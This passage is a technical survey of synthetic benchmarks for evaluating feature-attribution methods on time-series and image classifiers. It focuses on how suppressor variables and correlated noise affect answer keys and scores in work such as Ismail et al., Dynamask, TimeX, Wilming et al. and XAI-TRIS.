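Suppose a factory machine has one sensor for temperature and one for electric current, and both readings rise and fall with the load on the machine. The load has variance 1, and each sensor adds independent noise with variance 0.1. A fault in the temperature sensor adds 1 to its readings for a while. Even without a fault, the temperature readings have a standard deviation of 1.05, so a shift of 1 is hard to see. A model that also has the current can use it to estimate the load, and subtract 0.91 times the current from the temperature. This reduces the standard deviation to 0.44, which makes the shift much easier to see. The current is a suppressor variable because it is independent of the fault but varies with the load, as the temperature does.

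The temperature channel provides a second way to do this. If the load changes slowly, the model can largely infer the load during the fault from a temperature reading taken just before it. That earlier reading isn't affected by the fault either, so it is also a suppressor.

Using the current requires correlation between channels, and using the earlier temperature requires correlation over time within one channel. A benchmark can contain either kind of correlation without the other.

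### A shifted block in noise

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 datasets with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They combined ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background:

- independent Gaussian noise
- a sine wave plus Gaussian noise
- a wave whose amplitude and frequency vary at random
- an autoregressive process, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise
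- a continuous version of the autoregressive process
- a nonlinear autoregressive moving average (NARMA), in which each value depends on the previous ten and on a random input
- a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are random curves with a chosen correlation over time.

The channels were generated separately. In most layouts, the signal is a rectangular block in the grid of channels and time steps, with every cell raised by 1 in positive examples and lowered by 1 in negative ones. The block lies in the middle of the grid or moves from example to example, and it covers either more than 35% of the cells or less than 10%. In the "rare" layouts, the signal covers less than 5% of the cells, either in a few channels for most of the time or in most channels for a short time. In the "positional" layouts, the class determines where the block lies instead of whether its values are raised or lowered.

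They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM (which reads the series one step at a time), an LSTM variant that can attend to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They applied ten attribution methods to these networks, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepSHAP and sampled Shapley values, and compared the resulting scores with random ones. They reported results only for networks with an accuracy above 95%.

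To score a method, Ismail and colleagues select the highest-scored cells that together hold a given share of the total attribution, such as 10% or 20%. They replace these cells with fresh background noise and record how far the accuracy falls. They also compute two scores against the known block:

- *Weighted precision* is the share of the selected cells' attribution that falls on the block. When all cells are selected, it equals relevance mass accuracy.
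- *Weighted recall* is the share of the block's attribution that belongs to selected cells.

The weighting makes recall lenient, because a relevant cell with a score of zero drops out of the calculation. In the earlier example of four pixels, method 2 gave 0.97 to A and 0 to B, although both were relevant. Its weighted recall is 1 as soon as A is selected, while ordinary recall would be one half.

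### Methods that find the time but not the channel

Most combinations of network and method failed to recover the block, and many did about as well as random scores. The methods generally identified the right time steps but gave high scores to almost all channels within them, so recall for channels was very high and precision very low. Ismail and colleagues call this a conflation of the time and feature domains.

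The choice of network affected precision and recall more than anything else, and no method was clearly better than the others. A steep fall in accuracy after masking did not reliably indicate a good attribution, as the methods that caused the steepest fall usually had the lowest precision and recall.

Ismail and colleagues then gave the same data to an ordinary convolutional network as if the grid were an image. This network's gradients highlighted the block, while the TCN's gradients spread along the informative time steps. They also reshaped 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits into one channel of 784 steps, two channels of 392 steps, or 28 channels of 28 steps. The TCN's heatmaps were readable with one channel but harder to read with two or 28. Ismail and colleagues say the mathematical reason is an open question.

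It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the methods. A network trained on a limited number of examples may give some weight to noise channels, and a correct attribution would then highlight them. The large effect of the network type fits this explanation and a failure of the methods equally well.

### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods found the right times, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score times and channels separately and then combine the results. Temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) can use any attribution method as its basis:

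1. Compute the attribution for the original series.
2. Set all channels to zero at one time step, compute the attribution again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. This sum is the time score of that step.
3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel scores. At all other steps they are zero.
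4. Multiply the time score by the channel score.

With 50 channels and 50 steps, this takes 2,550 extra attributions if every step passes the threshold and 300 if only a tenth do. A variant that masks each channel once for the whole series takes only 100.

The following results are for the TCN. The accuracy column is the area under the curve of accuracy as cells are masked, where lower is better:

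| Method | Precision, middle block | Recall, middle block | Accuracy, middle block | Precision, moving block | Recall, moving block | Accuracy, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.0 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.2 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.0 |

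TSR improves the gradient on every score, but the gradient's scores are low to begin with. If the block covers more than 35% of the grid, spreading attribution evenly gives a precision above 0.35 at every level of masking. The gradient's precision is below 0.35 on both datasets, and TSR raises it above 0.35 only on the middle block. It's hard to say how good 0.381 is, because the table has no row for random scores and the exact chance level depends on which levels of masking are included in the area.

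The variant that needs less computation also suits these layouts unusually well, because a rectangular block is exactly the product of a set of times and a set of channels. If one channel mattered early in the series and another late, the product would also highlight each channel at the time when only the other mattered.

Another limitation of TSR is that it returns zero for every cell when it is based on the plain gradient and the model is linear. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so masking doesn't change it.

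### Neighbouring time steps as suppressors

Ismail and colleagues generated the channels separately, so a noise channel can't help a model remove noise from an informative one. In the autoregressive background, time steps outside the block can help, because the noise at each step has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise at the next, including across the edge of the block.

A model can remove most of the noise by subtracting 0.9 times the previous value from each value. What remains is fresh noise plus whatever the block contributes. A block of height 1 contributes 1 at its first step, 0.1 at each later step and −0.9 at the step after it ends. Weighting the remainders by these contributions gives the best linear classifier for a block at a fixed place. In terms of the original values, its weights in each informative channel are:

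| Time step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Last step before the block | −0.90 |
| First step of the block | 0.91 |
| Each step in between | 0.01 |
| Last step of the block | 0.91 |
| First step after the block | −0.90 |

Almost all of the classifier's weight lies at the two edges of the block. If the block is 30 steps long, 46% of the absolute weight lies on two steps that the answer key marks as irrelevant. With independent Gaussian noise, by contrast, all of the weight lies inside the block, spread evenly across its steps.

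Nobody has measured whether the trained networks make this comparison. It isn't necessary for high accuracy, because averaging a block of 30 channels and 30 steps classifies more than 99% of the examples correctly. Ismail and colleagues group their scores by network and method, not by type of noise, so the published scores don't show whether precision was lower on the autoregressive datasets.

Correlation over time also complicates the masking test. Ismail and colleagues argue that replacing cells with values from the original distribution keeps the data realistic. This holds for independent noise, but in a slowly changing series, a value drawn without regard to its neighbours creates a jump of a kind absent from the training data.

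### Hidden states and two answer keys

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) introduced three datasets to test FIT, a method for finding which channel explains a sudden change in a model's prediction. FIT compares the prediction before and after a time step, then measures how much of the difference one channel's new value accounts for. It fills in the other channels with values that are plausible given the past and that new value.

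The *Spike* data have three independent NARMA channels with random spikes. The label changes to 1 at the first spike in one particular channel and stays at 1, so the ground truth is that single spike. Most methods had an AUROC above 0.92, but AUROC can be high even for poor attributions when so few cells are relevant. LIME had an AUROC of 0.926 but an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of only 0.010. The chance level for AUPRC equals the share of relevant cells. FIT had an AUPRC of 0.866, and a version of occlusion that substitutes values from the real data did best with 0.932. Gradient-based methods lost precision because they highlighted all the spikes in the relevant channel, not just the first.

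In the *State* data, a system switches between two hidden states. The three channels have averages of 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5 in the first state and −0.1, −0.4 and −1.5 in the second. The label depends on the second channel in the first state and on the third channel in the second. The ground truth marks the channel that drives the label, but only when the state changes. The *Switch-Feature* data are similar but have three states and smoother curves. FIT had an AUROC of 0.798 on the State data and 0.720 on the Switch-Feature data, and no other method exceeded 0.6 on either.

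Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, used the State data with a different answer key. They point out that one channel drives the label at every time step, so they mark that channel's cell at each step as relevant, which amounts to a third of all cells. Their method, Dynamask, searches for a small set of cells that preserves the prediction when the rest are blurred with neighbouring values from the same channel.

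Under this key, Dynamask had an AUROC of 0.93 and Integrated Gradients 0.91, while FIT and the remaining methods had at most 0.85. Integrated Gradients scored 0.565 under the key of Tonekaboni and colleagues. Each group trained its own networks, so the key may not be the only cause of the difference. But a method that highlights the driving channel for as long as it matters is right under this key and mostly wrong under the earlier one.

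Neither key accounts for how a model can infer the state. The averages of the second and third channels both fall by 2 when the system moves from the first state to the second, and a network has to use both channels to determine which one drives the label. The unmarked channel is therefore informative, like the columns that identify a cluster in OpenXAI. Crabbé and van der Schaar criticise Integrated Gradients for marking 87% of the cells as important when only a third are, but the network may actually use some of the extra cells.

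The published settings leave the correlation over time uncertain. Under the switching probabilities printed in both papers, the next state doesn't depend on the current one. The state would then change at 18% of steps, and the first answer key would mark 6% of cells. But methods with an AUROC near 0.5 had an AUPRC of about 0.025 on the data of Tonekaboni and colleagues, which suggests the states changed less often. Tonekaboni and colleagues also say the probabilities vary over time, which the printed matrix doesn't show.

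### A known formula with an uneven answer

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested methods on a fixed formula instead of a trained network. The input has 50 channels and 50 time steps. The output is the sum of the squares of the relevant channels at the relevant times, and zero at other times. In one version, five channels matter for about half of the series, and in the other, about half of the channels matter for five steps. Each channel is a separate sequence with mild correlation over time (about 0.29 between neighbouring steps), but this correlation can't affect the correct answer because the formula ignores everything outside the relevant channels and times.

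All methods had a precision of at least 0.99. For recall, Dynamask scored 0.58 and 0.68 in the two versions, while occlusion, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values all scored 0.14. An exactly correct list of contributions would also score about 0.14. Recall here is averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, after rescaling the attributions so that the largest is 1, so it equals the average rescaled attribution of the relevant cells. The correct contribution of a cell is its square. Among 125 squared normal values with an average of 1, the largest is usually between 7 and 8, so the average after rescaling is about 0.13. Dynamask scores higher because its optimisation pushes every value towards 0 or 1, which matches an answer key made of zeros and ones.

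Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, later ran Dynamask on data closely modelled on the State experiment. Dynamask's precision was 0.711, compared with the 0.88 that Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported.

### Shapes, sequences and quiet stretches

A more varied set of signals came with TimeX, an attribution method from 2023. *TimeSAE* (2026) describes its four synthetic datasets:

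- In *FreqShapes*, the class depends on the shape of a recurring anomaly and on how often it recurs. An attribution should find these shapes.
- In *SeqComb-UV*, a single channel contains two separate stretches of 10 to 20 steps, each with a rising or falling trend. The class depends on which trends appear, so these two stretches carry the signal.
- *SeqComb-MV* places the two trends in different, randomly chosen channels. The ground truth marks both the time intervals and the channels.
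- In *LowVar*, the signal is a stretch of unusually low variance in one channel of a noisy series. The ground truth marks the stretch and the channel.

LowVar is a hard case for any test that deletes cells by setting them to a constant. A constant has no variance, so deleting cells this way creates a low-variance stretch, even where there was no signal before.

*TimeX++* (2024), which presents a successor to TimeX, reports these AUPRC scores:

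| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV |
|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 |

Dynamask did best in its own paper's experiments, but here it is well behind Integrated Gradients. Results on these datasets also depend heavily on the type of network. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) applied TimeX to an LSTM and a convolutional network. On FreqShapes, its AUPRC was 0.990 with one network and 0.749 with the other. On SeqComb-MV, it was 0.130 with the first network and 0.702 with the second. A ranking of methods from a single network is therefore weak evidence about the methods in general.

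### Evaluation scores that differ between classes

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the result of a deletion test on time series depends on the series' class and the values that replace the deleted points.

This could happen if series in class 1 contain a peak and those in class 0 contain only noise around zero. Replacing the peak with zeros makes a class 1 series look like class 0, so the model's confidence drops sharply. Replacing any part of a class 0 series with zeros leaves it looking like class 0, so attributions for that class get a poor score however good they are. Zhou and colleagues noticed a similar asymmetry with LIME, which can hide a watermark but can hardly add a missing one.

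*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, trains classifiers on synthetic series with a feature at a known place in time and scores each attribution in two ways. The perturbation score compares the model's confidence after altering the most relevant points with its confidence after altering the least relevant ones. The location score measures, with precision and recall, how well the attribution finds the true feature. The group expected the two scores to agree, since an attribution that finds the feature should also find the points whose removal matters. They looked for conditions under which the scores diverge by class. Gregor Baer later summed up both studies as showing that perturbation scores differ systematically between classes, which casts doubt on using them alone.

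Suppressors in the background can also make the two scores disagree, as with deletion tests and object masks on photographs. Even with an uncorrelated background, perturbation scores can contradict each other. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) injected features into 100-step series of independent noise and recorded their locations as ground truth. They tested 14 attribution methods by removing regions in two ways, either replacing a region with a simple substitute or generating a realistic new stretch from a statistical model. The score is the rank correlation between a region's attributed importance and the effect of removing it. Their own method, GRAIL, which also uses generated stretches, scored 0.872 with realistic removal and −0.184 with simple removal, while Integrated Gradients scored −0.288 and 0.568. Each method did well when regions were removed in the way that suits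 it. On real electrocardiograms the conflict was much milder, with scores of 0.828 and 0.374 for GRAIL and 0.518 and 0.426 for Integrated Gradients.

### A toolkit for adding signals to backgrounds

Researchers have usually written their own code for such experiments. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), released in March 2026, generates the data and scores the attributions. Each series is x = n + f, where n is the background and f is a feature that is zero outside a window, which the package stores as a mask. Users can choose backgrounds such as Gaussian noise, a random walk, a seasonal wave or a trend, and features such as a peak, a trough or a pulse. The scores include AUROC, AUPRC, relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy.

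Baer discusses the objection that such a mask may not reflect what a trained model uses. The usual reply is that an accurate model probably relies on the inserted feature if nothing else in the data distinguishes the classes. He warns that this reply fails if the generator introduces other differences between the classes, such as in their overall statistics.

His own example may contain such a trace. One class has a pulse of height 3 over 30 of 100 steps, the other has an oscillation, and the package is set to standardise the values. If it standardises each series separately, the pulse affects every other time step. A pulse that averages 1.5 over its window raises the mean of the series by 0.45, and subtracting that mean lowers the other 70 steps by the same amount. The oscillation averages about zero, so it causes no such shift. A model could then distinguish the classes using only steps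 outside the window, which the mask marks as irrelevant.

When the background is a random walk, the steps around the window play the same role as in the autoregressive data of Ismail and colleagues. For multichannel data, the package can generate an independent background for each channel and align the feature windows across channels. The signals then occur at the same time, but the noise in different channels remains uncorrelated.

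### Which correlations the datasets contain

| Dataset | Marked as relevant | Noise correlated over time | Noise correlated between channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues, Gaussian | Shifted block | No | No |
| Ismail and colleagues, autoregressive, NARMA and Gaussian process | Shifted block | Yes, across the edges of the block | No |
| Spike | First spike in one channel | Yes | No |
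| State | Driving channel, at changes or throughout | Unclear | Barely (at most 0.0125 within a state) |
| Switch-Feature | Driving channel, at changes | Yes | None specified |
| Fixed formula | Cells used by the formula | Yes, but the formula ignores it | No |
| TimeX datasets | Inserted shapes or stretches | Unclear | Unclear |
| GRAIL, synthetic | Injected features | No | Only one channel |
| xaitimesynth | Window of the feature | Depends on the background | No, if backgrounds are independent |

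In several datasets, the marked window therefore shares noise with the time steps next to it. In the datasets whose background is documented, the channels share little or no noise with each other, although the load on the machine would produce such shared noise.

This affects how far the main result of Ismail and colleagues applies to real sensors. They count it as an error when a method highlights all channels at an informative time, which is right for their data because the extra channels are useless. But on the machine, a method that highlights the current during a temperature fault describes the model correctly.

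The difference could be large. Suppose we add the same strong disturbance to all 50 channels of their Gaussian data, and the block covers 30 of those channels. The best linear classifier must cancel the disturbance, so its weights at each time step in the block add up to nearly zero. The 30 marked channels then get a weight of 0.4 each and the 20 unmarked ones −0.6 each. Half of the absolute weight is on unmarked channels, so the plain gradient would have a relevance mass accuracy of about 0.5 even though it matches the model's weights exactly.

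## A linear benchmark with suppressor variables

The benchmarks described so far contain suppressors by accident, if at all. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) builds a benchmark around them. It turns the two-feature example, x1 = y + d and x2 = d, into small images in which a disturbance covers part of the signal and also appears in a corner with no signal.

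### Signal, distractor and noise

Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and a class label y, which is 1 or −1. Its 64 pixel values are

x = λ1·a·y + λ2·d·ρ + λ3·η,

where d is now a pattern of 64 numbers and the random number ρ sets the strength of the disturbance. The three components are:

- The *signal* a·y depends on the class. The pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner and another, with the opposite sign, in the lower left.
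- The *distractor* d·ρ has one blob in the upper left corner and another in the upper right. Its strength ρ comes from a standard normal distribution and has nothing to do with the class.
- The *noise* η affects all pixels and is correlated between them, with a randomly generated covariance matrix.

Signal and distractor overlap in the upper left. A classifier can estimate ρ from the upper right and subtract the distractor from the upper left, so the upper-right pixels are suppressors by design. The correlated noise makes other pixels suppressors too. With the published settings, the noise correlation between two pixels is typically only about ±0.07, but the other 63 pixels together predict about half the noise variance in any one pixel.

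Wilming and colleagues rescaled the three components to the same overall size, so that λ1 sets the signal-to-noise ratio. They set λ1 to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 and split the remaining weight evenly between distractor and noise. Even at 0.08, the signal makes up about 1.5% of the total variance. For each value, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation.

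The benchmark applies the association rule of the data-based definition. The pixels that may count as important are

F⁺ = {j : X_j and Y are statistically dependent}.

In this benchmark, these are the pixels where a is not zero, which form the two blobs on the left. Wilming and colleagues justify the rule by how people read heatmaps. If a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, readers will usually assume that the region is correlated with the disease or even causes it.

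Both classes have normally distributed pixels with the same covariance, so the best possible classifier is a weighted sum of the pixels. Wilming and colleagues fitted logistic regression and an equivalent single-layer neural network. On the validation images, both models were almost always right at λ1 = 0.08 and performed at chance at λ1 = 0.

### From weights to an activation pattern

The weights of such a classifier are instructions for extracting the signal, and large weights can fall on pixels that don't contain it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a way to convert the weights into a map of where the signal is. (This is the preprint of the 2014 work behind the two-feature example.)

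A *backward model* estimates the signal from the data, ŝ = wᵀx. A *forward model* describes how the signal produces the data, x = a·s + ε, where ε is noise. The vector a is called the activation pattern, and its entries give the strength and sign of the signal in each feature.

To get from w to a, we can ask how well the classifier's output ŝ predicts each feature. With all variables measured from their averages, the number a_j that minimises the mean squared error of x_j − a_j·ŝ is

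a_j = Cov(x_j, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

Since ŝ is the weighted sum of the features, Cov(x_j, ŝ) = Σ_k Cov(x_j, x_k)·w_k. This is the j-th entry of Σ_x·w, the covariance matrix of the data times the weights. Dividing by Var(ŝ), which is the same for every feature, changes only the scale, so the activation pattern is proportional to Σ_x·w. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the general formula for a model with several outputs, A = Σ_x·W·Σ_ŝ⁻¹.

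In the two-feature example, let y and d each have variance 1. Then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The weights are (1, −1), so the pattern is

(2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

The suppressor drops out because its covariance with x1 exactly offsets its own variance.

Haufe and colleagues also give an example where the suppressor, x2, has the larger weight. The two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in x1 and the same mean in x2. The noise has variances of 1.02 in x1 and 0.15 in x2, with a covariance of −0.30. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with x1 and 0.04 with x2, but 0.92 with the best weighted sum, which weights x1 and x2 in the ratio 1 to 2. The difference between the classes raises the variance of x1 to 3.27, so multiplying the data's covariance matrix by the weights (1, 2) gives the pattern (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0).

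This works in general for linear discriminant analysis, the standard linear classifier for normally distributed classes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives its weights as Σ_x⁻¹·(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. Multiplying by Σ_x leaves μ₊ − μ₋, which is zero for any feature with the same average in both classes.

### Results on the 64 pixels

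Wilming and colleagues compared this pattern with LIME, SHAP, LRP, the gradient and several other methods:

- **Permutation feature importance (PFI)** shuffles one feature's values across the images and measures how many more errors the classifier makes. **Empirical model reliance (EMR)** does the same but measures the change in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.
- **FIRM** measures how much the model's expected output varies with the value of one feature. For a linear model and normally distributed data, it equals the activation pattern with each entry divided by the feature's standard deviation.
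- **PatternNet** and **PatternAttribution**, both by Kindermans and colleagues, estimate activation patterns for each neuron and use them when passing importance back through a network.
- **Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD)** is a generalisation of LRP.
- **Anchors** looks for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable when the others change.

With no signal, all methods performed at chance. As the signal grew, LIME, PFI and EMR levelled off at a median AUROC of about 0.6, while SHAP, DTD and LRP did moderately well. The activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution had nearly perfect scores at λ1 = 0.08. The correlation between each pixel and the model's output came next, but its results varied more because the distractor lowers a pixel's correlation with the class without changing its covariance with the class.

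In the example heatmaps, PFI, EMR and LRP assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contains no signal, than to the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor. They highlighted the pixels that help to remove the distractor.

Some of the low scores have other causes. PFI, EMR and Anchors highlight only a few pixels, and AUROC penalises them for leaving out parts of the blobs. Wilming and colleagues therefore also measured precision at a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the irrelevant pixels. The gap narrowed, but the ranking of the methods was similar. LIME's low score may be partly due to its approximation. In theory, LIME returns nearly the same map as the gradient of a linear model, yet Wilming and colleagues don't list the gradient among the methods that stalled at 0.6.

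In a harder version, the signal appears only in the upper left, where the distractor covers it completely, so just 8 of the 64 pixels are relevant. The classifiers became slightly less accurate because they had to rely more on the suppressors, and the precision of methods that credit suppressors fell considerably.

The near-perfect scores show that these methods follow the association rule, but provide little evidence that the methods describe the classifier. The answer key marks pixels that covary with the class label, and the activation pattern is the covariance of each pixel with the model's output. When the model is almost always right, its output closely follows the label, so computing the covariance with the label directly, without any model, should give nearly the same map. The methods also benefit from the signal occupying the same pixels in every image. Wilming and colleagues observed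 that the heatmaps of PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image hardly resembled that image and mostly reflected the statistics of the training data.

### Formulas for two features

In 2023, Wilming and colleagues worked out what many of these methods return for the simplest case, so that errors of sampling or training play no part. They use the linear classifier described earlier, for noise with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, and scale its weights to length 1, which gives

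w1 = α and w2 = −α·c·s1/s2, with α = 1/√(1 + (c·s1/s2)²).

The following table shows the results for variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and c = 0.8. The methods use different scales, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Method | x1 | x2 (suppressor) | Formula for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 | −α·c·s1/s2 |
| Deletion, rise in squared error | 1.02 | 0.25 | α²c²s1² |
| Permutation, rise in squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 | 2α²c²s1² |
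| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's formula for the pattern of x1 leaves out the variance of the signal itself. The value of 0.91 includes it.)

LIME also assigns importance to x2, and so does Integrated Gradients whenever x2 differs from the baseline. The paper gives squared values for Integrated Gradients, which a linear model would not produce. Deletion and permutation give x2 about a quarter of the importance of x1.

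Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor. The shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to the weight vector, so at these settings it changes x2 slightly more than x1.

Two common plots show why the methods differ. A *partial dependence plot* shows the average output when x2 is set to each possible value and x1 keeps its overall distribution. Here the plot is a line with slope −0.71. An *M-plot* averages the output over only the cases in which x2 has that value. When x2 is high, x1 tends to be high too, so the two effects cancel and the line is flat. FIRM uses the same conditional average as the M-plot, so it gives x2 an importance of zero.

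At c = 0, all the entries for x2 in the table are zero. When the noise is correlated, keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, since the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of x1.

The analysis covers only linear models and a suppressor with no signal. Wilming and colleagues expect real suppressors to contain a little signal, and acknowledge that their ground-truth importance is then unclear.

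### Why conditional Shapley values still credit the suppressor

The methods that give x2 zero attribution all use the correlations in the data. Conditional (observational) Shapley values use them too, but still gave the suppressor a nonzero attribution in the earlier four-case example. They also do this when the data are normally distributed.

Let y and d be independent standard normal variables, and take the model f = x1 − x2. For y = 1 and d = −0.5, the inputs are x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, and the output is 1. The expected outputs are:

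- With nothing known, it is 0.
- With x1 known, it is 0.25, because y and d contribute equally to the variance of x1 and the best estimate of y is half of x1.
- With x2 known, it is 0, because x2 is independent of y.
- With both known, it is 1.

Averaging over the two orders gives

φ1 = ½(0.25 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.625

φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375.

The interventional version gives 0.5 to each feature, so conditioning lowers the suppressor's score, but not to zero. In general, the conditional scores are (3y + d)/4 for x1 and (y − d)/4 for x2. On average, the suppressor receives about 31% of the absolute attribution in the conditional version and 41% in the interventional version.

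x2 gets all of its credit from the order in which x1 is already known. The value x1 = 0.5 could result from a high y and a low d or the reverse, and learning d shows which. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias. A *collider* is a variable with two separate causes, as x1 is here. Once we know its value, causes that were independent become statistically dependent. Any method that measures what a feature adds to other known features can pick up this dependence. The 2021 benchmark is consistent with this calculation. Wilming and colleagues ran SHAP with its option for correlated features, and it did only moderately well.

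### Is credit for a suppressor a mistake?

Those who call it a mistake point to how people use attributions. Haufe and colleagues (2024) call methods that credit such features "suppressor attributors". They argue that these methods may lead someone who wants to change an outcome to target a variable that has no effect on it in the real world. Clark and colleagues expect false discoveries when scientists use such methods to look for causes. Wilming and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a doctor sees that a model relies on a variable unrelated to the disease and wrongly concludes that the model is untrustworthy.

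Suppressors also complicate debugging. Clark and colleagues point out that a highlighted watermark may be a suppressor rather than a shortcut to the label, and that the model doesn't necessarily get worse on data without it. In the two-feature example, removing the disturbance leaves x1 = y and x2 = 0, so the model x1 − x2 is still always right. If the watermark were a shortcut, the model would lose accuracy without it, but the heatmap looks the same in both cases.

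Other researchers want an attribution to describe the model's computation. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) treats features with large weights as the ones that matter for the processing, and objects that multiplying by the covariance blurs this information over all sensors and time points. Janzing and others tie credit to a feature's effect on the output, and by that standard x2 should receive credit for its part in x1 − x2. Both are arguments about attribution in general, not specific defences of crediting suppressors.

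There is a practical reason to attribute importance to x2. Suppose the sensor that measures x2 fails and returns zero while the disturbance continues. The model then loses accuracy, as it did in the deletion test. Whoever maintains the sensors needs to know that the model depends on x2, but the activation pattern (1, 0) would suggest that x2 doesn't matter.

Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, raise a more general objection to the activation pattern. They predict properties such as a person's age from brain scans, and argue that the pattern can be highly misleading because it is the same whichever parts of the image an accurate model uses. For example, let x1 and x2 both equal y plus independent noise with variance 0.01, where y has variance 1. One model uses only x1, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only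 x2, with weights (0, 1). Their patterns are (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are almost identical, so the pattern can't tell us which feature a model uses.

Mauri and colleagues don't recommend reading the weights instead, since the weights don't explain why the model uses a feature. Their method derives the prediction weights from a forward model of how age changes the brain. It produces a map of the effect of age and a map of the weights, and they offer the first for interpretation. For brain imaging, *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) more cautiously suggests interpreting only the accuracy of such models, not their weights.

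Specifying the purpose of an attribution resolves much of the dispute. Haufe and colleagues made this distinction in 2013. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a brain function is located. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs a model that extracts the signal accurately, but the model's weights need not be interpretable. The data-based answer key suits the surgeon's question, but an engineer who used it to check which inputs the device depends on would count correct attributions as errors.

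Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the model can be useful, for example in debugging, but they consider it insufficient because correlated features can't vary independently in the real data. They suggest keeping only features that the model uses and that are also associated with the target. This would prevent the surgeon's mistake, but it would again leave the faulty sensor off the list.

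The association rule can itself miss important features because it considers them one at a time. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x1·x2. Each feature alone is independent of y, so the rule marks neither as important, although together they determine y. *cc-Shapley* criticises single-feature measures as insufficient. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with photographs, where objects of every class may appear in the same places, so only the way the pixels vary together indicates the class.

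## XAI-TRIS: shapes on uncorrelated, smoothed and photographic backgrounds

A weighted sum of the pixels classifies the 64-pixel images of Wilming and colleagues as well as any method can, so the task doesn't require a neural network. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues add three tasks that a weighted sum can't solve. They also generate every task with both independent and correlated background noise, so the two can be compared.

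### Four tasks and three backgrounds

The images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. Every dataset has 40,000 images in two classes. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the top left, the other an L near the bottom right. The shape is added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and places are the same, but the shape scales the background values instead of adding to them.
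- **Moved and rotated:** a smaller T or L lies anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **Exclusive-or (XOR):** both shapes appear in every image, and each either raises or lowers the pixel values. In one class the two shapes have the same sign, and in the other they have opposite signs.

In every task except the multiplicative one, an image is x = α·s + (1 − α)·b, where s is the shape, b is the background and α is the signal weight. Clark and colleagues first scale s and b to the same overall size. In the multiplicative task, x = (1 − α·s)·b.

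Each task comes with three backgrounds, which makes 12 datasets. The first background is white noise, with an independent normal value for each pixel. The second is the same kind of noise, smoothed with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The third consists of ImageNet photographs, cropped and scaled down.

The ground truth is the set of pixels the shape covers, including a narrow rim where Clark and colleagues blur its edge. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both shapes, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

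This answer key doesn't match the association rule of Wilming and colleagues in the XOR task, although Clark and colleagues write that it does in all three tasks with fixed positions. The XOR pixels are informative only in combination, like the two features in y = x1·x2, so the association rule would mark none of them. The answer key marks them, which is sensible but relies on a different definition of relevance.

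### Noise shared across the edge of a shape

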